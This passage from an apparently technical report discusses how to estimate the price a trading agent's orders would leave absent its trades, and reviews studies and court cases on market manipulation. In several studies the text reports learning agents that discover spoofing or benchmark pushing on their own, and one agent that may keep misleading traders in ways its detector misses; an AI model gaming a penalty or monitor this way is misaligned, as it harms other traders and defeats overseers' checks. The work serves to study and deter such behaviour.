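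That argument applies only partly to a trading agent. The trades inside the artificial orders came from real traders who had reasons for them, and the average trader may forecast badly. Designers train an agent to forecast well, so confounding should be worst in the agent's own orders.

In *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, a companion to their paper on impact decay, Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) assume that the average price move during an order is due to impact. They fitted price impact on about 190,000 parent orders in futures that Capital Fund Management executed between 2012 and 2022. An order took two and a half hours on average, while the firm's forecasts typically concern periods much longer than a day. The assumption is therefore reasonable for that firm, but it fails for an agent that predicts the next few minutes.

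### Removing the forecast, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to trade at random. If a coin toss decides whether the agent buys or sells, its orders are unrelated to the news, and the average price move in the direction of the order is its impact. If the stock trades 4 million shares a day at $100 a share, an order for 1 percent of that volume is worth $4 million. Under the square-root law, the agent overpays by two-thirds of 20 basis points on average, or about $5,300 per order. The 400 orders needed to detect the effect would cost $2.1 million, and the 10,000 needed to measure it to within 10 percent would cost $53 million, before fees and the cost of closing the positions.

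The designers can halve the total cost by making the random orders a quarter of the size, since each order then costs an eighth as much and they need four times as many. But they will have measured only small orders, and must rely on the square-root law to estimate the effect of large ones.

Randomly cancelling some of the agent's intended orders avoids paying for unwanted trades. But detecting an effect of 20 basis points this way takes 1,600 intended orders, half of which the agent never sends.

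Firms more often experiment with how they trade than with whether they trade. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed exact statistical tests for such experiments, prompted partly by a financial company that had run many of them to compare two ways of trading equity futures. These experiments can show designers which method moves the price more, but not how far either one moves it from the no-order price, because both methods place orders.

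Some orders are close to random without anyone paying to randomize them. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) studied more than 400,000 orders from portfolio transitions, in which an institution replaces one fund manager with another and has the old holdings exchanged for new ones. The change of manager determines these orders, so they depend little on the day's price forecast. The estimates describe large, scheduled orders and may understate the effect per share of an agent that looks for moments when the price is easy to move.

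Webster and Westray (2025), in *Getting More for Less*, combine many ordinary orders with a few random ones, using a technique called causal regularization. According to the *Risk* magazine article *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, the trader fits an impact formula to all the ordinary orders, with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and uses the random orders only to choose the strength of the penalty. Shrinking helps because the impact estimates tend to be too high. *Adaptive Execution* (2012), which presents an algorithm that learns its impact while trading, also finds that fits without such a penalty are more likely to overestimate it.

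In the example, the right amount of shrinking turns 30 basis points into 20. With only one coefficient to correct, the method doesn't reduce the number of random orders needed, since it still takes thousands to establish that the answer is 20 and not 15 or 25. The method needs fewer random orders per coefficient when one correction applies to many coefficients. If the designers estimate a separate coefficient for each of fifty stocks, and forecasts inflate all of them by the same proportion, then 10,000 random orders in total, or 200 per stock, can correct all fifty. Westray also expects the amount of shrinking to be more stable over time than the coefficients, which would further reduce the number of random orders needed. When the article appeared, nobody had tested the method in live trading, and the evidence for it came from simulated data.

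### Reducing the noise

Other methods do not correct the bias but make each order more informative. *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost* (Eisler and Muhle-Karbe, 2024) models a broker who buys 2,000 stock-index futures contracts, about 0.2 percent of daily volume, evenly over a trading day. The impact costs $145,000 on average, while the total cost varies by about $2.9 million from day to day because the market moves. After 1,000 such orders, the estimated impact cost is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

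Their improvement works because impact fades. An evenly spread order has most of its effect on the price in the first hour or so. After that, new impact roughly replaces what fades, so later price changes are almost pure noise. Giving more weight to the early changes raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 6 to 7, which would cut the number of orders needed by a factor of roughly 40.

Li (2024), in *Do price trajectory data increase the efficiency of market impact estimation?*, reached a similar conclusion for the Almgren–Chriss formula. The standard method uses the average price paid and a price some time after the order. Li replaces the average with two prices, one a tenth of the way through the order and one at its end. In a simulated example, this made estimates of transient impact about 51 percent more efficient and estimates of permanent impact about 21 percent more efficient.

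The prices of related instruments can also remove market-wide news from the measurement. In *Distilled Impact*, a study for the brokerage Proof Trading, Bishop fitted each US stock's daily moves in 2018 to those of seven exchange-traded funds that track the market, several industries and other common factors. Subtracting the fitted part from the stock's moves in 2019 left less noise than subtracting the market's move alone. The number of orders needed falls in proportion to the variance removed, so if the funds explain half of a stock's variance, a measurement that needed 400 orders needs only 200.

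### Averages that contain the agent's own trades

Traders often remove noise more simply, by comparing the price they paid with the size-weighted average price of all trades in the same stock over the same period. News moves both prices, so it cancels out, but so does most of the trader's own impact. Bishop calls this a circularity problem, because the trader's orders influence both prices.

Suppose the agent buys steadily for an hour and raises the price evenly from $100.00 to $100.20. The agent and everyone else trade at an average of $100.10, so comparing their average prices shows no cost to the agent. If the designers used this average as the benchmark, the gap between the price and the benchmark at the end of the hour would be 10 cents, when the true effect is 20. If the agent then held the price at $100.20 for another hour, the average would rise to $100.15 and the gap would shrink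 to 5 cents, so the penalty would fall the longer the agent kept the price up.

Eisler and Muhle-Karbe compare an order's price with the average market price while the order runs. This reduces the noise from about $2.9 million to about $450,000, but it also cancels most of the order's impact cost, leaving only about $11,000 of $145,000. The lower noise helps them measure a different cost, the one a broker incurs by paying slightly more than the mid price.

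### What a wrong impact model costs

Hey and colleagues studied what happens to a trader who relies on an incorrect impact formula. Their futures data gave an exponent of 0.48 (standard error 0.025). Assuming proportional impact instead halved the share of price variation that the formula explained, so that assumption is clearly inconsistent with the data. The best estimate of the time over which impact fades was 0.2 days, but using a value ten times larger or smaller reduced the explained share by less than 2 percent.

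The assumed time over which price impact fades affects a trader's profits far more than it affects how well the model fits the trader's records. Suppose a trader's forecasts lose their value over about a day and impact really fades over 0.2 days. By the approximate formula Hey and colleagues derive, assuming half the true fading time costs about 2 percent of the attainable profit, and assuming twice the true time costs about 10 percent. Assuming four times the true time makes the strategy lose money, because the trader trades too aggressively. The mistake would barely be visible in the trader's own records. Hey and colleagues advise choosing, from the values the data allow, the ones that lead to less trading.

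A designer who uses the formula for a penalty has no equally safe choice, because an overestimate penalizes honest orders too much and an underestimate penalizes pushing the price too little. The half-lives tried earlier on the five-slice purchase gave very different gaps, and if other markets are like these futures, how well each half-life fits the data will do little to show which is closest. The methods that use fading to reduce noise have the same weakness, and Eisler and Muhle-Karbe assume that the fading time is known.

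### An average effect or a figure for each trade

The evidence supports a benchmark based on the average effect of many similar orders rather than a separate measurement for each trade, because a single order's effect of 20 basis points has an uncertainty of 200 basis points.

An impact formula estimates only the average effect of an order. When designers subtract modelled impact from the observed price to get the benchmark, the gap between the two prices depends only on the agent's trades, not on what the price did that day. This keeps the noise out of the reward, and the designers could calculate the penalty in advance for each size and speed of order. Two identical orders receive the same penalty even if one moved the price by 40 basis points and the other didn't move it.

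Designers can't easily measure how much the effects of such orders differ. Suppose the true effect averages 20 basis points but varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 10. This raises the variance of the observed price moves by 0.25%. Detecting that increase would take about 1.3 million orders, even if designers knew the ordinary variance exactly and price moves followed a bell curve. Such variation is plausible, since according to the review *Order flow and price formation* (2021), impact may depend on market conditions and the execution method.

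More elaborate models try to reconstruct individual cases. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) compares the market with and without an order under the same random shocks, which requires a model of how the market responds to the order. Thumm and Chen tested their network on bursts of one-sided trading in cryptocurrencies and Nasdaq stocks. Its 80 percent prediction intervals contained the later price only about half the time. When they gave the network invented bursts at quiet moments, it predicted price effects that did not occur. Even in a simulator, where they could rerun the market without the order, they concluded that there was too much noise to certify the accuracy of estimates for single cases.

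Large pushes are easier to detect than ordinary orders, especially when the agent repeats them. In the closing-price example, the agent raises the close by 40 cents in ten minutes, but a stock of this kind typically moves about 32 cents in that time, so one close proves little. Over ten closes, the standard error of the average falls to 10 cents, and a 40-cent effect is clear, provided the agent wasn't also buying on good news. A 10-cent push takes about 40 closes to detect, and a 2-cent push takes about 1,000.

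## Experiments in simulated markets

Rerunning a simulated day without the agent's orders, as described earlier, gives an exact no-order price at every moment. How useful that price is depends on how the simulated traders react.

### Running the same day twice

*ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) describes software that makes it fairly easy to rerun a simulated market without the trading agent. The software simulates a stock exchange modelled on Nasdaq, in which traders communicate only by sending messages. Each run needs a start time, an end time, a list of traders, a model of message delays and a random seed, the number that determines the run's random draws. The software pauses whenever the trading agent is due to act, gives it the state of the market, and resumes with the action it chooses. For the run without the agent, designers keep the same seed and have the agent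 do nothing throughout.

The other traders may still act differently in the two runs. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, describes a common type called a zero-intelligence trader, which places orders at largely random prices. In his example, one of them values a share at $99.80 and draws a random profit target of 25 cents, so it plans to bid $99.55. But it will buy immediately if an offer gives it at least half that profit, at about $99.67 or less. Suppose the cheapest offer is $99.66 in the run without the agent, so the trader takes it. In the run with the agent, the agent has just bought those shares and the next offer is $99.70, so the trader posts its bid at $99.55 and waits. The trader has the same valuation and random draw in both runs but places a different order, which changes the market for the next trader to arrive.

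The price difference between the two runs therefore includes everything the agent's orders set off, including chance effects. Suppose the simulated close typically varies by 32 cents between seeds, and the agent's push raises it by 10 cents on average. With unrelated seeds, the typical error in the difference is 45 cents, and designers need about 80 pairs of runs to distinguish the push's effect from zero. If a shared seed keeps the two closing prices 95 percent correlated, the typical error falls to 10 cents and four pairs are enough. If one missed trade leads to many others, the correlation may be close to zero by the end of the day, and sharing a seed would barely reduce the error.

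In that case a single pair gives an exact no-order price that is still a poor basis for a penalty. The agent's orders did raise the close by 50 cents, but mostly by chance, and on another seed the same orders might have lowered it by 30 cents. Penalizing the agent for the absolute gap from one pair weakens the deterrent as much as using a benchmark with a random error of that size.

The second run gives an exact price only because the designers wrote every rule that produced it, so a paired run measures how the simulated traders respond to orders, not how real traders would.

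A simulator also supplies the fundamental value. In the markets Byrd describes, the program sets the path of each stock's true value in advance, trades don't affect it, and traders receive noisy observations of it. Byrd points out that without such a series, nothing would make a new stock trade near $5 rather than $5,000. Because designers know the true value, they can check whether an agent's order moved the price towards it or away from it.

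When simulated traders estimate value from a source the agent can't influence, each new arrival tends to pull a distorted price back, which may make manipulation look weaker than it would be in a real market. Real traders take some of their information from the price itself, which is why the distortions in gasoline futures that Pirrong examined often outlasted the trading that caused them.

### Choosing how the other traders react

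Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* uses two kinds of background trader. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book, while heuristic belief learners use it to predict prices. A belief learner looks at which recent bids and offers led to trades, estimates the chance that an order at each price will trade, and chooses the price with the highest expected profit.

A spoofer's cancelled orders can mislead only traders who read the order book. In a simulator with only zero-intelligence traders, runs with and without the spoofing orders would give almost the same price, so a penalty on the price gap would be close to zero. Adding belief learners would produce a gap from the same orders. Both results are exact for their own market. By choosing how many traders read the order book, the designers therefore also choose how heavily spoofing is penalized.

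Generative simulators replace this choice with data. Designers train a neural network on recorded order messages until it can produce a plausible next message from the recent ones, then sample from it repeatedly to generate an artificial trading day. To add an agent, they insert its orders into the stream and let the network continue from there.

Comparing the artificial days with real ones, on measures such as volatility and the bid-ask spread, shows whether the network reproduces an undisturbed market, but not whether it responds realistically to added orders. To test that, designers can submit parent orders of various sizes and compare the average price change with the square-root law. For an order of 1 percent of daily volume in a stock that moves 2 percent a day, the two Tokyo estimates discussed earlier imply a change of 17 or 30 basis points, so a simulator that produced 100 would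 fail the test.

A simulator that gave 25 would pass, but it could still be wrong about manipulation. Recordings mostly show ordinary trading, so the network learns from few examples of someone buying half the market's volume in the last ten minutes. It also inherits the confounding in the recordings. If real buyers foresaw part of a rise, the network will produce the whole rise even when an agent buys for no reason, so a paired run in it would overstate the price gap.

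### Losing trades that move a reference price

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a scheme much like the purchase at the close. Its "benchmark" is a reference price, the volume-weighted average price of all trades. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single security, one unit at a time, over 10,000 time steps, and each arrives at the market about 50 times. The security's fundamental value varies around 100,000.

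The manipulator also holds contracts that pay according to the reference price on 40 units, though it may hold at most 10 units of the security itself. If the reference price rises by 100, or 0.1%, it earns 4,000 on the contracts, enough to cover overpaying by 400 on each of ten units.

The manipulator follows the same rule as a zero-intelligence trader but shifts every price it offers in the direction that helps its contracts. It can choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. If it gains from a high reference price, a shift of 2,500 can lead it to buy units for more than it believes they are worth.

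Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 simulations of each combination of strategies and used the results to look for equilibria, in which no trader would do better by switching strategy. They tested three kinds of market, which differed in how much the fundamental value moved and how accurately traders observed it. They also tested both contracts that gained from a higher price and contracts that gained from a lower one. In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose the shift of 2,500.

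The manipulator earned less from trading than in an equilibrium without manipulation, but more in total. The ordinary traders also earned more, because the manipulator gave them better prices, so they had no reason to avoid it. Whoever held the other side of the contracts bore the loss. The combined gains from trading the security itself fell, because the manipulator's favorable prices led traders to take positions they would not otherwise have wanted.

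The baseline in this comparison is closer to the innocent-conduct price than to the no-order price, because the manipulator still trades when it isn't manipulating and has its own reasons for holding the security. The other traders may also settle on different strategies when there is no manipulation. Finding the baseline price took a search over strategies, which would require a great deal of computation to repeat for each training episode.

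The manipulator in that experiment chose from strategies its designers had written, including ones with losing trades. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how to trade from the rewards it receives. They also report that the manipulator does worse in the market but more than makes up for it on the reference price. Its market trades are the uneconomic trades that Ledgerwood and Carpenter suggest looking for.

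### Learning to manipulate from little data

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked how much data a trader needs before it can profit from pushing a price. Their market is the one described earlier, where a trade's permanent impact grows with its size to the power 0.1. They compared a learning agent with an optimizer that calculates the most profitable round trip from a price-impact formula. The optimizer is given the correct formula but has to estimate its parameters from simulated parent orders. The learning agent has no formula, observes only its holdings, the time and the price, and trains for 500 episodes of 21 steps. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues defined the manipulative moves in advance, whereas this agent chooses only how much to buy or sell.

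Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the highest of their three volatility settings from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, which gave a typical move of 0.0168 per step. In this setting, with 500 parent orders, the estimated exponent is 0.99 with a standard error of 1.88, when the true value is 0.1. The method only allows estimates between 0 and 1, so 0.99 is close to the highest possible estimate. The standard error is wider than that whole range, so the data hardly constrain the exponent.

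The last column of the table gives the share of a purchase's true permanent impact that a benchmark using the estimated formula would subtract from the observed price. The purchase is 0.05 units, roughly the size the learning agent seems to have settled on.

| Typical price move per step | Parent orders | Estimated exponent (true value 0.1) | Standard error | Share of the push in the estimated gap |
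|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 500 | 0.99 | 1.88 | 4% |
| 0.0168 | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 62% |
| 0.0030 | 500 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 13% |
| 0.0030 | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 0.0020 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 74% |
| 0.0020 | 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 86% |

The estimates don't improve steadily because luck plays a large part in them. Every estimated exponent is too high, which understates the impact of small trades most. With the formula in the first row, the estimated gap would contain about 58 percent of the push from a purchase of 0.95 units, near the top of the range in the sample, but only 4 percent of the push from 0.05 units. An agent penalized using this formula would learn to push the price with small purchases.

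Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested each method on 1,000 new simulated round trips. Because the optimizer's result depended heavily on which parent orders it received, they repeated its whole procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

| Average profit, in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash | Move of 0.0168 per step | Move of 0.0030 | Move of 0.0020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer with the true numbers | 48 | 25 | 23 |
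| Optimizer with estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Optimizer with estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At intermediate volatility, the learning agent makes a small profit that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The optimizer with the same amount of data loses about a hundred times what the best plan could earn. A likely cause is that the estimated trading cost is also very uncertain, and the optimizer trades far too much when the estimate is too close to zero. With ten times as much data, the optimizer roughly breaks even. The paper counts this result as a significant profit, but only 5 percent of the repetitions differed significantly from zero, which is about what chance alone would produce. At low volatility, the optimizer with 5,000 orders does better than the learning agent.

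At the highest volatility, no method earns a reliable profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that volatility prevents traders from exploiting the opportunity, but their test could hardly have detected the agent's gain. The spread of the agent's profits is consistent with purchases of about 0.05 units a step at all three volatilities, so it appears to follow much the same plan in each. That plan earns about 0.0005 on average at every volatility, and at the highest it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish this from zero. An agent can therefore keep pushing a price even when tests of its profits no longer detect a gain.

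The push itself is just as hard to detect. Twenty purchases of 0.05 units raise the price by about 0.0015, while other price movements over the same steps are typically 0.013 at intermediate volatility and 0.075 at high volatility. A designer using the pre-trade price as the benchmark would need to average more than 300 round trips to detect the push at intermediate volatility and more than 10,000 at high volatility.

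The highest volatility setting, 0.0168, is also too high for the stock it was taken from. It describes how far the price moves over a whole parent order, but the model applies it at each of 21 steps. For a price that starts at 1, this makes the price over the whole order about 4.6 times as volatile as the stock's. Spreading the volatility over the 21 steps gives about 0.0037 per step, which is close to the intermediate setting at which the agent does profit.

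The paper's text also seems to swap two calibration ratios. It gives the ratio of volatility to the permanent-impact coefficient as 56 and the ratio of volatility to the trading-cost coefficient as 167. Its parameter table lists a volatility of 0.0168, an impact coefficient of 0.0001 and a cost coefficient of 0.0003, which makes the ratios 168 and 56. The reported profits fit the table. With the ratios in the text, the best plan of twenty equal purchases and one sale would earn about 44 times as much.

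It is unclear how much the agent discovered, because the rules and the printed reward nearly determine the order of its trades. It did have to learn their size, since the rules allow purchases of up to 15 units a step but this plan makes money only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units. The simulated market is also unusually easy to exploit. Almgren and colleagues estimated a permanent impact exponent much nearer to 1 from real orders, which leaves less to gain.

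Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, report much larger profits. Their agent trades against 20,000 simulated retail traders who follow recent price moves, and its only reward is its return after 2,000 trading days. An evolutionary search adjusted its neural network by keeping and varying the versions that did best. The agent learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days, in which it bought for 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days partly by buying and selling at the same time, sold for 130 days and then waited. It gained 37.7 percent on average over 20 seeds and made money on all of them.

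Zhou and colleagues reran the trained agent in paired runs on a fixed set of seeds, removing one market rule at a time instead of the agent's orders. The average return was 36.7 percent with all the rules in place. Removing the daily price limit, the price effect of simultaneous buying and selling, or the agent's ability to sell quietly gave returns between 37 and 40 percent, so none of these rules was the source of the profit.

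The impact formula appears to be the source. When they made impact proportional to size, the self-sustaining cycles disappeared. In a simplified version of their equations, the cycles continued even after they removed the retail traders. Their market applies a square-root curve to each day's net orders separately, with only a slow pull back towards the starting price. That resembles the formulas that fail the round-trip test, so the 37.7 percent may come largely from a flaw in the simulator. A gap penalty in such a market would deter the agent from a scheme that might not work elsewhere.

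### A tested penalty for spoofing

Byrd's 2022 experiment comes closest to testing a penalty against manipulation, though it doesn't measure prices. Its penalty, described earlier, shrinks the reward for profitable trades when a detector finds signs of spoofing.

Byrd's simulated market has 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders who compare the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. A hand-written spoofing program buys shares, places bids just below the best one, waits for the fast traders to push the price up, then sells its shares and cancels the bids. He used this program to generate examples for the detector. Of 2.6 million sequences of twenty order actions, 84,666 came from spoofing. The detector needed only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to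 buy or sell. In testing, the chosen version raised 36 false alarms and missed one case.

He then replaced the program with learning agents. He trained each for ten simulated days, tested it for ten more, and repeated this ten times. The table gives average daily results. The detector's score runs from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result for each slower order-book trader |
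|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Rewarded for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward reduced by the detector's score | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Choice of actions adjusted by the detector | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The agent in the second row learned to spoof without being told to. The penalty in the third row cut the detector's score by nine-tenths and the profit by two-thirds. The method in the last row leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the detector's score. It did slightly better on both measures.

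The amount of profit sacrificed depends on the comparison. The $61,764 comes from an agent whose waiting orders were for 2,500 shares. With waiting orders of 1,500 shares, the agent rewarded for profit alone made $120,997.

Byrd concludes that the penalized agent profits without spoofing, but his paper defines spoofing as a high score from the detector. He therefore uses the same detector to set the penalty and to judge whether it worked. The fast traders' losses give some reason to doubt his conclusion. Among these traders, each of the slower ones still loses about 48 times as much in the market with the penalized agent as in the market where the agent can't place waiting orders, and the agent's own profit is 49 times as large.

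There may be an innocent explanation, since the penalized agent can post bids and wait for sellers, which the agent in the first row cannot do, and patient buying can be profitable in itself. Or the agent may be misleading the fast traders in a way the detector doesn't recognize, perhaps by leaving its bids in place for longer. To help decide between these explanations, designers could do a paired run, repeating the test days on the same seeds without the agent's waiting bids, and check whether the price still rose before its sales. If the rises disappeared, that would suggest the agent's bids were still moving the price in the original run.

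The detector also ignores an order's size and its effect on the price, so a bid for 10 shares and a bid for 10,000 shares get the same score if the sequence of actions is the same. A gap penalty would lower the reward for the large bid and barely change it for the small one. However, the detector needs no estimate of the no-order price, and an agent can train on its score even when the market is extremely noisy.

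### The missing experiment

None of these experiments subtracts a price gap from an agent's reward. A useful test would run in a simulator, where the exact gap is known and can be used to evaluate the results. It would give the agent both a reason to manipulate the price and legitimate trading to do. The market would include traders who read the order book, and the reference price would be the average over the last ten minutes of the day. The agent would hold contracts on that price and, on some days, also have a client's order to fill.

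Designers would train separate copies of the agent on different rewards:

1. profit, including the contracts;
2. profit minus a penalty on the exact gap, averaged over many paired runs;
3. profit minus a penalty on a gap from an impact formula, fitted to 500 parent orders in one version and 5,000 in another;
4. profit minus a penalty on the gap from the pre-trade price, adjusted for a market index;
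5. profit with the contracts credited at the benchmark from the fitted formula;
6. profit reduced by Byrd's detector.

They would then judge every copy by the exact gap in the reference price on new seeds and by the cost of filling the client's orders. The exact-gap penalty shows the best that any benchmark could do, and its effect on the client's orders shows how much honest trading a perfect benchmark would still discourage.

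The most informative comparison would set the exact gap against the fitted formula's estimate of it. Before training, designers can measure what share of the exact gap the formula captures on ordinary orders. If that share falls sharply during training, the agent has learned to push the price in ways the formula misses. The earlier calculation with cancelled orders predicts such a fall, and this experiment would show how large it is when agents have to discover these methods themselves.

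The experiment should vary the number of contracts, because a fixed penalty deters manipulation much less as the agent's exposure grows. It should also test the trained agents in a second simulator with a different mix of traders. An agent that stopped manipulating only because one set of simulated traders made it unprofitable may start again when the traders change.

The amount of computing is manageable. Twenty pairs of runs for each of 500 training episodes come to 20,000 runs for one copy of the agent. This is less than half the number that Shearer and colleagues ran for a single combination of strategies, although their markets had only eleven traders.

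## But-for prices in court and enforcement cases

Lawyers use the term "but-for price" for the price that would have held without the accused's conduct. Removing all of a trader's orders gives the no-order price, and removing only the improper ones gives the innocent-conduct price. An economist estimating the but-for price for a case analyzes one episode, often years later, and expects an opposing expert to look for mistakes. A training reward needs an estimate at every step, and no one checks each one.

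### Soybeans in Chicago, 1989

Ferruzzi was an Italian conglomerate that processed and exported soybeans. In the spring and summer of 1989 it held a large position in soybean futures at the Chicago Board of Trade, along with most of the soybeans that sellers could deliver against them. On 11 July it held 57 percent of outstanding July contracts, while the next two largest holders had 6.5 percent between them. After trading ended that day, the exchange ordered large traders to sell down their positions over the contract's five remaining trading days.

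In *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets*, Pirrong measures a corner by adding up the price changes that a contract's usual relationship with other prices doesn't explain. He compares the expiring contract with September and November soybean futures, the cash price in central Illinois (where sellers could not deliver against the contract), and the value of the oil and meal that a bushel yields. He estimates the usual relationships from daily data for 1982 to 1995. The table covers periods when Ferruzzi's position was in the news.

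| Unexplained change in the expiring contract, compared with | May contract, 2–8 May | May contract, 2–19 May | July contract, 23–30 May | July contract, 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September futures | 4.45% | 5.16% | 5.58% | −4.87% |
| November futures | 4.86% | 5.03% | 7.25% | −5.33% |
| Central Illinois cash price | 1.90% | 2.08% | 2.07% | −5.50% |
| Oil and meal | 3.38% | 5.90% | 2.27% | −8.50% |
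| All four together | 2.83% | 4.15% | 3.20% | −6.38% |

In early May, Ferruzzi took large deliveries. By late May, the May contract had stopped trading and other firms expected a squeeze in July. On 20 July, traders learned that Ferruzzi had sold nearly everything.

The chance of a 2.83 percent rise in five days would have been about 3 in a billion if the usual relationship had held and its errors had followed a bell curve. Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve implies, so Pirrong also compared this rise with every other five-day stretch in the sample. It was four standard deviations above the largest one. For the July contract, the chance was about 1 in 10,000 assuming a bell curve and 4 in 10,000 without that assumption.

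These probabilities show that something unusual happened to the price, but not who caused it. The timing of the July moves is better evidence of who did. On the day after the exchange's order, the July contract fell 1.75 percent more than the other prices predicted. It then rose an unexplained 3.16 percent over two days when traders feared that Ferruzzi would defy the order, and collapsed once the firm had sold. The price followed news about Ferruzzi's position in both directions.

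Physical evidence supports the same conclusion. In the last full week of May, Chicago received 1.32 million bushels more than Pirrong had forecast from past shipments. Over the next three weeks, it shipped out 3.09 million bushels more than forecast. Some barges carried soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago warehouses while others carried soybeans back down. On 8 May, taking delivery in Chicago and shipping the soybeans to the Gulf of Mexico cost 20.5 cents a bushel more than buying soybeans already there.

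Ferruzzi blamed a dock strike in Brazil for the high July price, and others pointed to fears of a drought. Pirrong uses relative prices to argue against both explanations. A drought threatens the next harvest, so it should raise the November price more than the July price, but the July price rose relative to the November price. A strike in Brazil should raise prices most at the Gulf, where most American soybeans leave the country, but Chicago prices rose relative to Gulf prices.

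Pirrong's estimates of how far the price rose are less certain than his finding that it rose. The true distortion should lie between the estimate based on prices in other places and the estimate based on later contracts. For the May contract, that range is about 2 to 5 percent, and Pirrong puts the distortion at about 5 percent, the top of the range. The estimate based on oil and meal prices should also fall within the range, but by 19 May it was above it. For July, he puts the distortion at as much as 10 percent, while all four prices together imply a collapse of 6.4 percent on the day it ended.

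The Chicago Board of Trade fined Ferruzzi the largest amount in the exchange's history, and Ferruzzi paid $21.5 million to settle a class action. Ferruzzi admitted no wrongdoing in either case, so neither produced a ruling on the size of the distortion. In the influential *Indiana Farm Bureau* decision, the CFTC's majority had already held that price data alone could not show whether a manipulation had occurred, and required a broad examination of supply and demand. Pirrong wrote partly to show that this holding was wrong.

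A trading agent's designers could copy the price comparison almost unchanged, but with coefficients estimated only from earlier years, whereas Pirrong's sample includes 1989 and runs six years past the event. Contracts on the same commodity move closely together, so the comparison is far more precise than one between a stock and a share index. The standard error implied by his May result is 0.49 percent over five days, or about 0.22 percent a day. On a $100 price that is 22 cents, compared with the $2 that the example stock in earlier sections typically moves in a day.

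Even so, the method suits large distortions. A 40-cent push on a $100 price would be less than two standard errors over a day, too little to convict a trader. Pirrong warns against applying the tests mechanically. He also points out that regulators who intervene during a corner have less evidence than those who wait until it ends, because they can't see what happens to prices and shipments afterward.

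### A price that moved without being artificial

In a corner, economic evidence can show that a buyer cared more about raising the price than about getting the goods. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, the court rejected the conclusion that the regulator drew from the same kind of comparison.

The CFTC accused the trader Don Wilson and his company, DRW, of manipulating a futures contract on three-month interest-rate swaps. The contract rarely traded, so the exchange could set its daily settlement price from bids alone. DRW held contracts that gained when this price rose, and it placed bids during the minutes used to set it. The CFTC compared the settlement price with rates on ordinary swaps and argued that DRW had pushed it above them.

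DRW answered that the two instruments were worth different amounts. The holder of the futures contract receives gains in cash each day. If the contract gains when interest rates rise, the holder can invest that cash at the higher rates. An ordinary swap adjusts for this benefit, but the futures contract did not, so the contract should have cost more than the matching swap.

Suppose the swap implies a price of $100.00 for the contract, the extra benefit makes it worth $100.50, and DRW's bids raise the settlement price to $100.40. DRW would have profited from anyone who sold to it at its bid. The comparison with the swap shows a 40-cent distortion, although the bids moved the price closer to the contract's value.

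After a trial, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled against the CFTC in late 2018. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), he rejected the theory that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and so makes the price artificial. He found a legitimate economic rationale for DRW's trading and held that such trading could not support a charge of manipulation or attempted manipulation. Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, notes that Wilson had admitted trying to move the price and had succeeded.

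Under the ruling, DRW's bids could move the price by 40 cents without making it artificial. A gap penalty would penalize DRW for the full 40 cents. The innocent-conduct price here is the observed price, because a trader with no outside exposure could have placed the same bids for profit.

Skadden points out that the court's ruling conflicts with several CFTC settlements with financial institutions. In those settlements, the CFTC treated trading as attempted manipulation if the trader intended to affect a settlement price, even when the trades also served as a hedge. A firm that trains an agent to meet the settlements' standard would penalize far more trading than one that follows Judge Sullivan's ruling. The gap penalty is closer to the CFTC's standard but stricter, because it penalizes effects that nobody intended.

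The case also shows a weakness in comparison benchmarks. A model fitted to past prices learns how the contract used to trade relative to the swap. If the market had underpriced the contract for years, the model would reproduce that error, and a penalty based on it would fall on the first trader who corrected the price.

### Bank Nifty and Jane Street

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* on 3 July 2025. SEBI barred Jane Street, an American trading firm, from the Indian market and told it to deposit ₹4,843 crore (about 48 billion rupees) as unlawful gains. It made the order without first hearing the firm.

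The allegation concerns Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on days when its options expired. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, the firm supported the index by buying in the cash and futures markets while it built large positions in index options that would gain from a fall. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) counts 21 such days between January 2023 and May 2025.

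SEBI's figures for January 2023 to March 2025 show where the money came from:

| Market | Gain or loss, ₹ crore |
|---|---|
| Index options | 44,358 |
| Stock futures | −7,208 |
| Cash shares | −288 |
| Index futures | −191 |
| Total | 36,671 |

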